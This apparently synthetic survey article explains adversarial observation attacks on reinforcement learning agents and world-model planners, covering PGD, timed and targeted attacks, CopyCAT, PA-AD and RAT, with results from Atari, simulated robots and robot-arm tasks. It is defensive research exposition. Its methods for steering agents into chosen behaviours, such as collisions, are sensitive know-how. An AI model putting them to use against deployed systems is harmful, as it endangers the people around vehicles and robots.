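# Targeted and Untargeted Attacks on Planning and Sequential Decision Models

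## What an attack on a decision-making model optimises

An adversarial attack on a decision-making model is a small, deliberate change to what the model observes, designed to make it act badly. Research on such attacks began with image classifiers, neural networks that label pictures. Pixel changes too faint for a person to notice can make a classifier give the wrong label, and any wrong label counts as a success for the attacker. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that models that act are different, because the harm from a wrong move in a game or on a road depends on which move the model makes and when. The attacker therefore has to decide what to optimise.

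An untargeted attack aims to cause any failure or loss of performance in the victim (the trained model or agent under attack). A targeted attack aims to cause one specified action, state, behaviour or unsafe event, such as a collision. "Targeted" and "untargeted" can also describe the function that the attacker's algorithm maximises, which does not always match the attack's aim.

### From observation to action

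A policy maps observations to actions, usually by assigning a probability π(a | x) to each possible action a given observation x. Reinforcement learning improves the policy by trial and error to collect more reward, and the total reward in an episode is called the return. In the Atari game Pong, the observation is the screen, the actions move a paddle up or down, and the return comes from the points.

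A world model is a learned model that predicts how a situation will develop under candidate actions. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish world models from policies by function. A policy maps information to an action, while a world model maps a state and an action to possible consequences. Something else therefore has to turn the world model's predictions into a choice. In many systems this is a planner, a procedure that scores candidate action sequences and picks one.

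LeWorldModel, the victim in Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), *Spoofing the Latent State*, is simple enough to describe whole. An encoder compresses a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels into a latent state, here a vector of 192 numbers. A predictor takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. The user specifies the task with a picture of the desired end result, which the same encoder turns into a goal vector g. The planner then looks for the actions that minimise

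C(a₁, …, a_H) = ‖ẑ − g‖²

where ẑ is the latent state that the predictor expects after the last action. The search works by repeated guessing. *When the World Lies* (2026) sets out the loop: sample a batch of action sequences, roll each one through the world model, rank them by cost, keep the cheapest, refit the sampling distribution around those, and sample again. With the 300 samples and 30 rounds that Bhosikar and colleagues use, one act of planning compares 9,000 imagined futures. The system acts, looks again and replans. Several other recent world models, among them DINO-WM, PLDM and V-JEPA 2-AC, plan in much the same way, according to *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026).

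Agents of the Dreamer family train inside their world model. At run time, an actor network chooses each action directly from the latent state, without search. A second network, the critic, estimates future return. In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) benchmark attacks on four such agents. They stress that part of the latent state is recurrent, so it carries memory from one frame to the next.

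All these systems run in a closed loop, in which the agent's actions change what it observes next. If an attacker alters a single frame, the true state stays the same, but the agent acts on the altered frame, and the next state follows from the true state and the mistaken action. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) writes this as P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, π(· | s̃ₜ)), where s is the true state and s̃ is what the agent sees. Every later observation comes from that new state, even if the attacker alters no more frames.

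The same formula limits the attacker. A perturbed observation affects the future only if it changes the decision at that step, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in their survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. In an example from Pong by Lin and colleagues, a perturbation at time step 25, when the ball is far from the paddle, does the agent no harm. A similar perturbation at step 84 makes the paddle move down when it should move up, and the agent misses the ball.

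That limit holds for a policy that reads only the latest observation, which is how Schott and colleagues write theirs for convenience. If the policy has memory, an altered frame can change its recurrent state and cause a wrong action some frames later. When Zhang and colleagues attacked only half of each episode, attacking the first half generally did more damage than attacking the second, although both attacks altered the same number of frames. They attribute this to corrupted memory. That is plausible, but an early attack also leaves the robot's body in a worse position with more of the episode remaining, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

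### The threat model

A threat model specifies what the attacker can alter, what the attacker knows and how large a change is allowed. The usual threat model in this field assumes that training is over and that the attacker edits only the inputs, leaving the weights, environment and reward unchanged. This excludes backdoors, the subject of *When the World Lies*, in which the attacker tampers with the world model during training, and physical interference such as moving another car.

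The perturbation budget ε caps the change to each input value. If x is the clean image and δ the perturbation, the victim receives x + δ with

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

which means that no single entry of δ may exceed ε in size. At ε = 4/255, a pixel value of 100 on the usual scale from 0 to 255 may become anything from 96 to 104. The cap applies to each value separately, so the attacker may shift all of them at once, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528.

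A white-box attacker knows the victim model's weights and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker sees only outputs and has to estimate gradients from hundreds or thousands of queries, or build the perturbation on a stand-in model and hope it also works on the victim. White-box access is a more realistic assumption when developers publish their weights. The attack on LeWorldModel, for example, needs access only to the public encoder, not to the predictor or the planner.

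### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box method is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) did much to establish it. Given a loss L that the attacker wants to raise, PGD works as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the clean image.
2. Compute the gradient of L with respect to every input value.
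3. Move each value by a small step α, up or down according to the sign of its gradient.
4. Pull any value that has strayed further than ε from its clean value back to the limit, and return to step 2.

To lower a loss, the attacker reverses the sign of the step. The older fast gradient sign method takes one step of the full size ε. Zhang and colleagues take ten steps of ε/10. Bhosikar and colleagues take a hundred steps of that size, then twenty more in whole brightness levels so that the result is a valid 8-bit image. This takes about half a second per frame.

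A small perturbation can have a large effect because it changes many input values at once. To first order, a signed step of size ε raises the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute gradients over all input values. Each contribution is tiny, but they add up, whereas the contributions of random noise mostly cancel. Researchers therefore run a matched-noise control, which uses random noise of the same size as the attack, to show that the direction of the perturbation matters. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the gradient attacks cut returns far more than noise did.

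Mądry and colleagues also tested how much the starting point matters by restarting PGD 100,000 times on individual images from two standard classification datasets. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, so for a fixed loss on a classifier, PGD gets about as high as gradient methods can. Tuning the attack matters more against agents in a closed loop. *WMAttack* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) automated the choice of attack method and settings against the agent DreamerV3 on Atari games, and raised the normalised drop in reward from 0.497 to 1.034. Its search could also choose a larger ε, so the gain may come partly from larger perturbations. Tuning also can't show whether the attacker chose the right loss to maximise.

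### Three families of objective

The first family asks for damage in general. In its long-term form the attacker minimises the expected return,

minimise E[R(τ)]

where τ is the whole trajectory under attack and R(τ) its return. In its short-term form the attacker maximises the action error at a single step,

maximise D(π(· | x), π(· | x + δ))

where D measures the difference between the clean and the perturbed choice of action: the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, say, or the squared distance between two steering commands. Return takes consequences into account, but the attacker can seldom differentiate it, because the environment stands between the action and the reward. The usual way round is to train a second network by reinforcement learning to produce the perturbations, which is expensive to prepare and cheap to run afterwards. Action error needs only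 the victim and one frame. The price is that it treats all deviations of the same size alike, whether or not they hurt anyone.

Zhang and colleagues include a loss that falls between these two, which lowers the critic's estimate of future return. It has a gradient and takes future rewards into account. But a Dreamer actor does not use the critic when choosing an action, so lowering the critic's estimate does not guarantee a bad action.

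The second family asks for something specific. The attacker writes a reward of their own, R_adv, and solves

maximise E[R_adv(τ)]

with R_adv equal to 1 if the vehicle crashes, for instance, and 0 otherwise. The single-step version pulls the policy towards a chosen action by minimising D(target, π(· | x + δ)). An attacker can also name a state for the agent to reach. *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals* (2018) prefers the reward formulation because it can express a target state and other things too; "keep driving in circles", for example, has no single end state. The border with the first family is thin. Set R_adv to −R and the formula is return minimisation again.

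Representation-divergence attacks, the third family, ignore actions and rewards altogether. The attacker maximises the distance between the victim's clean and perturbed internal states,

maximise ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖²

to which Zhang and colleagues add the same term for the recurrent memory. The attraction is that the attacker needs to know nothing about the task. However, a distance has no preferred direction, and a large internal change may leave the chosen action where it was. Wang and colleagues describe a chain that runs from the latent state to the predicted futures, from there to the estimated costs and the ranking of plans, and only then to an action and to harm. A disturbance can die out at any link.

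An attack on the latent state can also be targeted. Bhosikar and colleagues render a second scene, identical to the real one except for the position of the object the robot must push. They encode this scene as z_target and minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z_target‖². The target is on-manifold, meaning that it resembles the states the model was trained on.

### Attack goal and surrogate loss

The attack goal is the outcome in the world that the attacker wants, and the surrogate loss is the quantity the attack optimises to try to achieve it. Lin and colleagues' strategically-timed attack involves both, though they don't use these terms. Its goal is to minimise the agent's reward while perturbing only a few frames. Solving this exactly means choosing the frames and the perturbations together, a problem that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. Lin and colleagues instead used a heuristic that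 waits until the agent strongly prefers one action over another, then uses a targeted loss to push it towards its least preferred action, even though the goal is untargeted.

Their enchanting attack is targeted in both respects. The attacker chooses a target state, uses a video-prediction model to search for a sequence of actions that leads to it, and perturbs the current frame so that the agent takes the first action. After each step, the attacker plans again in case the last perturbation failed.

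| | Untargeted surrogate loss | Targeted surrogate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted goal | Push the policy away from its clean output to lower the return (Zhang and colleagues) | Push the agent towards its least-preferred action to lower the reward (Lin and colleagues, timed attack) |
| Targeted goal | Maximise planning error or latent distance in the hope of a crash | Steer the agent step by step to a chosen state (Lin and colleagues, enchanting attack) |

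The pairing at the bottom left can make sense where large errors of any kind tend to lead to the same disaster. On a narrow bridge, for example, most swerves would make a car crash, but in an empty car park the same attack would only make it drive erratically.

Wang and colleagues warn that an attack's loss defines what the attacker optimises but does not by itself establish how the attack caused the failure. If a latent-distance attack lowers the return, the scrambled latent state is a likely cause, but the same altered image may have affected the action by another path. They ask researchers to report the deepest effect they demonstrated, whether that is a changed internal state, a changed plan, a changed action or a real safety violation.

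### The cheapest mistake

The loss an attack optimises can differ from the attacker's goal, even for a single decision. A car approaches an obstacle, and its driving model scores three actions: brake 2.0, steer 1.8, accelerate 0.5. The model chooses the highest-scoring action, which is to brake. Steering would be harmless because the next lane is empty, but accelerating would cause a collision.

An attacker who wants any change of action has to close a gap of 0.2, after which the car swerves safely round the obstacle. An attacker who wants the collision has to close a gap of 1.5. Suppose each 1/255 of budget closes 0.3 of whichever gap the attacker works on. The untargeted attack then changes the action at ε = 1/255. The targeted attack still fails at 4/255, where it has closed 1.2, but succeeds at 6/255.

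A larger budget does not necessarily make the untargeted attack dangerous, because the attack in effect targets the runner-up action. The softmax function, the usual way to turn scores into probabilities, gives brake 0.49, steer 0.40 and accelerate 0.11. A standard untargeted loss is −log of the probability of braking. Its gradient pushes the brake score down and pushes each other score up in proportion to that action's probability, so steering, the runner-up, gets nearly four times the push that accelerating gets.

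The gaps are measured in scores, but the attacker changes pixels. If the image influences the score for accelerating much more strongly than the score for steering, causing the collision could take a smaller change to the image than causing the steering mistake. With these numbers, the influence on the accelerating gap would have to be more than 7.5 times as strong, because that gap is 1.5 and the steering gap is 0.2.

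Lin and colleagues' rule would work well here because the least-preferred action is also the dangerous one, but the two can differ. If there were a fourth action, "reverse", with a score of 0.1, and the road behind were empty, the same rule would make the car reverse without causing harm.

The harmless swerve results from the surrogate objective, not from the untargeted goal itself. The surrogate counts a changed action at one moment and ignores what happens next. If a crash reduced the agent's return more than any other outcome, an attacker who could minimise return directly would cause a collision whenever the budget allowed it. Even with the surrogate, the swerve may not stay harmless in a closed loop, because it puts the car in a new lane with a new view of the road, and the attacker can perturb the next frame too.

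## Atari agents: lowering the score or luring the agent to a chosen state

Researchers first attacked game-playing agents with a method from image classification, aiming only to lower the score. Within about two years, they could also steer an agent to a chosen state, make it pursue a chosen reward, or make it copy another player.

### Every frame as a classification problem

Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the fast gradient sign method to every frame an agent saw. Unlike labelled photographs, game frames come with no correct answer to push the model away from, so Huang and colleagues assumed that the agent plays well and treated its preferred action as the correct label. Their loss is therefore −log of the probability of that action, the same untargeted loss as in the braking example.

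A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the future return of each action and always takes the action with the highest estimate. A small change to the image usually doesn't change that choice, so the gradient of the choice with respect to the image is zero almost everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore used a softmax to convert the estimates into probabilities, but only when computing the attack.

They tested DQN and two algorithms that learn action probabilities directly, TRPO and A3C, on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a budget of ε = 0.001 often cut the return by half or more. That is about a quarter of one brightness level in an 8-bit image, so saving the attacked frame as one would erase the attack. The result shows how sensitive these networks are, but an attacker could make changes this small only by writing directly into the numbers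 the network reads.

Concentrating the same total perturbation budget on a few pixels reduced performance even more. In Pong, the most effective perturbation of this kind added a fake ball below the real one. Perturbations computed on one agent also reduced the performance of other agents trained on the same game, even with a different algorithm, though by less.

### Choosing the moment

Kos and Song (2017) worked on the same problem independently in *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* and asked how many frames an attacker needs to perturb. Perturbing every tenth frame did a Pong agent little harm. Perturbing frames only when the agent predicted high future reward worked much better, although the two attacks altered nearly the same number of frames per episode (125 and 120).

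The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues uses a different signal, the gap between the agent's most and least preferred actions:

c(s) = max π(a | s) − min π(a | s)

The attacker perturbs the frame only when c(s) reaches a threshold. Lin and colleagues tested this attack on DQN and A3C agents in Ms. Pac-Man, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps lowered the return as much as attacking every step.

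However, the strength of the agent's preference does not measure how much harm a mistake would do. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the preference gap with a forecast of where wrong actions would lead. Their attacker trains a model of the game, tries out short sequences of wrong actions in it, and attacks only if one of them leads to a dangerous enough state. Two attacked steps were enough to make the agent miss the ball in both Pong and Breakout, while the timed attack needed six in Pong and five in Breakout.

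The difference was larger in TORCS, a car-racing simulator, where the forecasting attack achieved in one step what took the timed attack about 80. The timed attack tended to strike on straights, where the agent strongly preferred one action but a single wrong action was not critical. The forecasting attack struck near corners, where the car was already unstable.

To use the forecast, Sun and colleagues had to write a measure of danger for each game, such as the distance between ball and paddle, and train the prediction model on about 20 million frames. For Atari, the model predicted the console's memory contents because the screen does not give the ball's position directly. They also trained an attacking agent that needs no hand-written measure. It beat the victim in each of the two Atari games by attacking at three steps.

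### Luring the agent to a state

Lin and colleagues' enchanting attack also relies on prediction, but the attacker chooses the state the agent should reach. To find a path there, the attacker runs essentially the same search as LeWorldModel's planner. In each round, the attacker evaluates 2,000 action sequences and keeps the 400 whose predicted final frames are closest to a picture of the target state. Unlike the planner, the attacker then has to trick the agent into carrying out the plan.

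Lin and colleagues generated each target by saving the game, playing H random actions and recording the resulting screen. They then restored the saved game and tried to lure the agent to that screen. An attack succeeded if the final screen was within a fixed pixel distance of the target. The success rate exceeded 70% in three of the five games when H was below 40. It was lower in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies behave randomly and the video model predicted less accurately.

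The 70% figure is weak evidence of how often the attack could cause a chosen disaster. Random play can reach all of these targets by construction, but an attacker might want a state that is much harder to reach. Pixel distance can also miss a small but decisive difference, such as a ball just past the paddle instead of just in front of it. Over a few steps, an unattacked agent might also end up close to the target, but Lin and colleagues give no success rate for unattacked agents. Sun and colleagues thought the method unreliable because long-range prediction is hard.

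### Imposing a new reward

In *Sequential Attacks on Agents for Long-Term Adversarial Goals*, Tretschk, Oh and Fritz placed a second network in front of a frozen Pong agent. This network reads the incoming frames and perturbs them before they reach the agent. They trained the two networks as a single agent, using ordinary Q-learning on the attacker's reward and updating only the perturbation network. Because that network learns the effects of its perturbations from play, the attacker doesn't need a video model or a plan.

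The attacker earned one point each time the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge, whether or not the opponent was there to return it. The eight victims had all learned to win at Pong. Without the attack, they collected around 100 of these points in 40,000 frames by accident, but under attack they collected about as many as agents trained from scratch to hit the centre. The attack budget allowed a typical change of about four brightness levels per pixel, which is visible but would not hamper a human player. Larger budgets gave erratic results, perhaps because training was unstable.

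Tretschk and colleagues also tested a simpler attack, in which an agent trained for the centre reward chose each action and one gradient step pushed the victim towards it. Against the five victims they had trained themselves, this attack induced the chosen action 86% to 95% of the time and earned roughly as much reward as the perturbation network. Against three downloaded victims with longer training, it induced the action only 49% to 61% of the time and earned much less reward than the network. The perturbation network was clearly better only against victims that a single gradient step could not reliably control.

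The attacker needs the victim's weights, a copy of the game and a full training run, and must train again for each new victim or reward. Later attacks on simulated robots adopted the idea of learning to induce a target behaviour.

### Copying another player

In *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin (2019) questioned how realistic the earlier attacks were. An Atari agent usually takes its four latest frames as input, so an attacker who perturbs all four at every step is altering the agent's memory of frames it has already seen. Hussenot and colleagues let the attacker change only the newest frame.

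The goal was to make a DQN agent follow the policy of Rainbow, a stronger agent for the same game. A stronger agent was deliberately chosen because a rise in score to Rainbow's level very probably means the attacker has taken control, whereas almost any disturbance can lower a score.

Controlling the agent required larger perturbations than ruining its play. When each frame got its own perturbation, a limit of about 0.2 brightness levels was generally enough to reduce DQN to the level of random play. Bringing DQN close to Rainbow's score took about 1.5 levels in Space Invaders and 0.5 in Air Raid. One gradient step was enough to ruin the agent's play, but not to control it.

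Computing a new perturbation for every frame may be too slow in a live game. In the final version of the work, *CopyCAT* (2019), Hussenot and colleagues prepared one fixed mask δₐ for each action a. They optimised each mask over 10,000 recorded frames to

maximise E[log π(a | o + δₐ)] subject to ‖δₐ‖∞ < ε

where o is the newest frame; a further term controls the overall size of the mask. During the game, the attacker shows Rainbow the true frame, sees which action it picks and adds the mask for that action.

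With ε at about ten brightness levels, DQN took the intended action more than 99% of the time and matched Rainbow's return in Space Invaders, HERO and Air Raid. Weaker masks that produced the intended action 85% of the time did not raise DQN's return to Rainbow's. With a single gradient step on the newest frame, DQN took the intended action at most about 75% of the time in Space Invaders, and its return did not reach Rainbow's in any of the three games.

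A success rate of 85% would be respectable against a classifier, where each image is a separate trial. In a game, the attacker may need to succeed at every action in a sequence of H actions. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, they all succeed with probability pᴴ. For 40 actions, that is 0.2% when p = 0.85, 13% when p = 0.95 and 67% when p = 0.99.

This calculation underestimates an attacker who can recover from a miss. Rainbow picks each action based on the current game state, and the enchanting attack replans so that it can also recover. The success rate an attacker needs also depends on the task. In Tretschk and colleagues' Pong experiment, 86% to 95% was enough, probably because many actions matter little while the ball is far from the paddle.

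Later work also used precomputed perturbations simply to lower the agent's score. In *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021), applying one to a simulated walking robot took about 0.03 milliseconds, a tenth of the time a new gradient step took.

### A targeted loss for an untargeted goal

Steering the agent also turned out to be a better way to lower the score than an untargeted attack. Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) explain why with a small grid world in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The routes to the prize and to a trap both begin with a move to the right. An untargeted attack pushes the agent away from that move because the agent prefers it, so the agent misses the prize but also avoids the trap.

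In Qiaoben and colleagues' attack, the attacker first trains a "deceptive policy" that plays the game for the lowest possible score, then perturbs each frame so that the victim's action probabilities match those of the deceptive policy. The attacker learns the harmful action from the game itself, whereas Lin and colleagues' timed attack used the victim's least preferred action as a guess at the most harmful one.

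They compared this with Huang and colleagues' loss on DQN agents, at the same budget in each game. The table gives the average return for one gradient step and for ten PGD steps, rounded except in Pong.

| Game | No attack | Huang and colleagues' loss, 1 step | Huang and colleagues' loss, 10 steps | Deceptive policy, 1 step | Deceptive policy, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qbert | 9,402 | 275 | 210 | 194 | 14 |
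| Space Invaders | 509 | 80 | 172 | 47 | 0 |
| BeamRider | 2,252 | 189 | 211 | 308 | 7 |
| Pong | 20.5 | −20.6 | −21.0 | −21.0 | −21.0 |

Extra optimisation steps did not reliably strengthen the untargeted attack. In Space Invaders and BeamRider, the agent scored higher under the ten-step version than under the one-step version. The targeted attack needed the extra steps, and with only one it was weaker than the untargeted attack in BeamRider. Pong scores can't be used to compare the methods because they cannot fall below −21. Each average covers only five episodes, and the targeted attack's advantage was smaller against some other agents. Against agents trained with PPO, another common algorithm, Qiaoben and colleagues compared their attack with a different untargeted loss, which maximises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the clean and the perturbed action probabilities. With ten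 steps in Space Invaders, agents averaged 166 under the deceptive-policy attack and 172 under the untargeted one, a difference well within the spread between episodes.

Qiaoben and colleagues also derived a limit on how far the attacked agent's return can stay above that of the deceptive policy. One term in it is

2γC√(β₀/2) / (1 − γ)²

where β₀ is the largest mismatch between the two policies in any state, C bounds the cost of a mismatch, and γ is the discount factor, the weight given to a reward one step later. The quantity 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. It appears squared because a mismatch can occur at every step and each one can alter all the steps that follow. At γ = 0.99, the factor is 10,000. This is a worst-case bound and real games are far more forgiving, but it shows how small failures to control the agent can accumulate.

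Attacks on undefended agents now leave little score to remove. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network that uses its earlier perturbations to generate the next one, and improved on previous reward-lowering attacks by about 3%. Defences have changed attack results more. According to *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the best defences based on diffusion models, which are generative models trained to remove noise, can weaken budget-limited attacks even when ε is large.

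## Simulated robots: inducing a chosen behaviour or minimising reward

An Atari agent chooses from at most 18 actions, so an attacker can target the one it ranks lowest. A simulated robot can set each motor's force anywhere within a range, so the attacker has no such list to choose from. In MuJoCo, the physics simulator used in much of this research, observations are usually lists of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. Hopper, a single hopping leg, receives 11 numbers, and the four-legged Ant receives 111. The attacker may change each number by up to ε.

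These robots earn reward mainly by moving forward. Researchers first studied how much an attacker could reduce that reward, and later whether an attacker could make a robot perform a specific behaviour.

### The lowest return needs a particular behaviour

The standard untargeted attack on these robots maximises action error. This can make a running robot stumble and bring its return down towards zero, but pushing the return far below zero requires better-coordinated movement. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner that moves in two dimensions, gains reward for forward speed and loses some for effort, so its lowest returns come from running backwards. An attacker who only wants to minimise return therefore has to induce a particular gait.

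Qiaoben and colleagues also tested their deceptive-policy attack on these robots, again training the deceptive policy before the attack. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduced PA-AD, an attack that learns what to aim for while it is attacking the victim. PA-AD has two parts, a "director" and an "actor", which work as follows at each step on MuJoCo robots.

1. The director, a network trained by reinforcement learning, sees the true state and proposes an action â for the victim to take.
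2. The actor, an optimiser that does no learning, searches within ε for the observation s̃ that minimises ‖π(s̃) − â‖, the distance between the victim's action and the proposed one.
3. The victim acts on s̃, and the director receives the negative of the victim's reward.

When the victim samples its actions from a probability distribution, the director instead proposes a direction in which to shift the probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far in that direction as the budget allows. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that at least one of the strongest possible attacks always lies at that limit, so the director has to search only over directions.

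This division makes the attacker's learning problem smaller. An earlier attack called SA-RL trains a network to output the perturbation, which for Ant means 111 numbers at every step, whereas a director proposes only eight motor forces. The difference is much larger with images. In the Atari game RoadRunner, a DQN agent averaged 46,278 points without an attack and 43,615 under SA-RL. PA-AD, with the same budget and number of training steps, reduced the agent's score to zero.

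Like the deceptive-policy attack, PA-AD uses a targeted surrogate loss for an untargeted goal. The table compares both with an attack that maximises action error. The figures are average returns over 50 episodes for victims trained with PPO.

| Robot | Steering attack tested | ε | No attack | Random noise | Maximum action error | SA-RL | Steering attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Deceptive policy | 0.15 | 5,861 | 5,528 | 1,648 | −493 | −841 |
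| Ant | PA-AD | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | −872 | −2,580 |
| HalfCheetah | Deceptive policy | 0.15 | 7,102 | 5,336 | 1,799 | −658 | −315 |
| HalfCheetah | PA-AD | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | −660 | −356 |
| Hopper | Deceptive policy | 0.07 | 3,290 | 2,850 | 1,869 | 637 | 112 |
| Hopper | PA-AD | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 636 | 160 |
| Walker | Deceptive policy | 0.15 | 4,491 | 4,275 | 902 | 880 | −30 |
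| Walker | PA-AD | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,086 | 804 |

Steering the robot lowered the return much more than maximising action error did in all eight comparisons. The numbers are comparable only within a row. On Walker, for example, random noise did less harm at the larger budget, so the two experiments must have differed in some other way.

SA-RL did best on HalfCheetah. Sun, Zheng and colleagues prove that a perfect director in PA-AD would produce the strongest possible attack, but a director trained for a limited time may not be perfect. Unlike PA-AD, SA-RL also works without the victim's weights, so it may suit an attacker with limited access and a small observation to perturb.

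A targeted attack can be weak if its target is poorly chosen. Qiaoben and colleagues also tested an attack that pushes the victim towards actions its critic rates badly. It did less damage than maximising action error on all four robots, and less than random noise on HalfCheetah. Their explanation is that the critic estimates what will happen if the victim makes one bad move and then behaves normally, whereas the attacker will interfere with the next move too. An action the victim could normally recover from can therefore lead to a fall when the attack continues.

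Qiaoben and colleagues also prove that targeted attacks can produce every policy that untargeted attacks can, and more. Their proof assumes a budget large enough to make the victim follow any target. With a small budget, the attacker may be unable to make the victim follow the deceptive policy, and the theorem no longer guarantees that targeted attacks have an advantage.

### How RAT learns and imposes a behaviour

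An attacker's goal may have little to do with the victim's reward. *RAT* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a robot that collects coins. A reward-minimising attack keeps the robot away from the coins, but the attacker might want it to run into a bomb. The RAT attack trains an intention policy, an adversary and a weighting function together.

The intention policy learns the behaviour the attacker wants. A person compares pairs of short clips of the robot and marks the one closer to that behaviour. RAT fits a reward model r̂ to these choices, using the formula

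P(clip A preferred) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

where R_A and R_B are the sums of r̂ over the two clips. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), then trains the intention policy to collect as much of this reward as possible. The intention policy controls the robot directly, so it can try out actions that the victim would never take.

In RAT, the adversary is a network that outputs a vector Δ with entries between −1 and 1. The victim receives s + εΔ in place of the true state s. RAT trains the adversary to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the victim's action distribution under this perturbation and the intention policy's.

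The weighting function decides which moments matter most. Reinforcement learning algorithms of this kind keep past experience in a replay buffer and draw training examples from it. RAT multiplies the mismatch in each state by a learned weight h(s), so the adversary minimises

E[h(s) · KL(π(· | s + εΔ) ‖ π_int(· | s))]

where π_int is the intention policy. To learn the weights, RAT takes a trial training step for the adversary and checks whether the perturbed victim now does better at the desired behaviour, as judged by the intention policy's own value estimates. A state's weight rises if reducing the mismatch there also improves that result.

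### What RAT achieved

Bai and colleagues tested RAT on Meta-World, a set of tasks in which a simulated robot arm handles doors, windows, drawers and faucets. Each victim was a SAC agent trained for a million steps on one task. In one group of tests, the attacker tried to make the arm move an object to a chosen spot far from its intended destination. The attack succeeded if the object ended up within 5 cm of that spot. In the other group, the attacker tried to make the arm do the opposite of what it had learned, such as closing a window instead of opening it. Bai and colleagues judged these attacks by Meta-World's own success criteria.

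The main baselines were SA-RL and PA-AD, adapted to pursue the attacker's reward instead of minimising the victim's. Bai and colleagues ran each with a reward learned from comparisons, as in RAT, and again with the true reward for the target behaviour. The table gives the average success rate over four tasks, with the lowest and highest task averages in brackets.

| Attack | Object moved to chosen place | Opposite task |
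|---|---|---|
| RAT | 82% (73–91) | 97% (92–99) |
| SA-RL, true reward | 75% (58–99) | 40% (7–81) |
| SA-RL, learned reward | 18% (4–40) | 23% (2–63) |
| PA-AD, true reward | 1% (0–5) | 39% (10–89) |
| PA-AD, learned reward | 1% (0–4) | 44% (10–79) |
| Random noise | 0% | 2% (0–6) |

RAT had the highest success rate in seven of the eight tests. The exception was one of the window tests, where SA-RL with the true reward succeeded 99% of the time and RAT 73%. RAT's results in that test varied widely, with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points.

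PA-AD was usually the strongest attack on the MuJoCo robots, yet it almost never moved an object to the chosen place. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch in the training data, since the attacker learns from the perturbed victim's behaviour, which rarely resembles the target behaviour. This explanation fits the difference between the tasks. An attacker trying to slow a runner gets useful feedback every time the runner stumbles, but an arm trained to close a drawer may never take the object anywhere near the attacker's chosen spot, leaving few successes to learn from.

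Removing parts of RAT one at a time supports this explanation. Averaged over four tasks, the full method succeeded 90% of the time. Success fell to 86% without the weighting function, 53% without the combined policy that collects training data, and 11% without the intention policy.

The intention policy serves the same purpose as Qiaoben and colleagues' deceptive policy but is trained with a different reward. Both learn the behaviour by acting directly in the environment rather than through the victim, and then give the attacker an action to aim for in each state. Bai and colleagues did not test the deceptive-policy attack with the reward for the target behaviour, so it is hard to tell how much RAT's other parts add to the earlier idea. RAT also trains its adversary using gradients through the victim's policy, which SA-RL cannot access, and this may explain some of the difference in their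 results.

Bai and colleagues also attacked expert-level Decision Transformers downloaded from a public repository. These models learn control by predicting actions from recorded sequences of behaviour. Under attack, a cheetah ran backwards and did a push-up with its body at 90 degrees, while a walker balanced on one foot and appeared to dance. These demonstrations show that the method isn't limited to SAC agents, but they are image sequences without success rates, so they give little evidence of how reliably the attack works.

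### Is reward too generic?

Bai and colleagues argue that rewards "lack the expressiveness to adequately encode complex safety requirements". This is a fair criticism of attacks that use the victim's own reward. In the coin example, a robot that stands still and one that hits the bomb straight away both collect nothing and have a return of zero, so an attacker minimising the return has no reason to prefer the bomb. Other harmful behaviour might barely reduce the victim's return. For example, an attacker could want a self-driving car to pass a particular shop, which might take only a short detour.

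An attacker can write a reward that differs from the victim's, as Tretschk and colleagues did in Pong. RAT learns a reward from preferences and trains a policy to maximise it. In RAT's experiments, the preferences came from a script that always gave the correct answer. Bai and colleagues already had a true reward for each target behaviour, which they gave to two of the baselines. Learning from preferences is most useful for behaviour that is easy to recognise but hard to put into a formula, such as dancing.

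RAT induced chosen behaviours better than two adapted attacks, but none of the attacks in the comparison minimised the victim's own reward. The results therefore don't show how often ordinary reward minimisation would have caused the same behaviours. In some cases it could do so often, because making the cheetah run backwards is close to what an attacker would do to minimise its return, and an arm that closes a window it should open probably earns little reward too.

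### Other ways to specify a target

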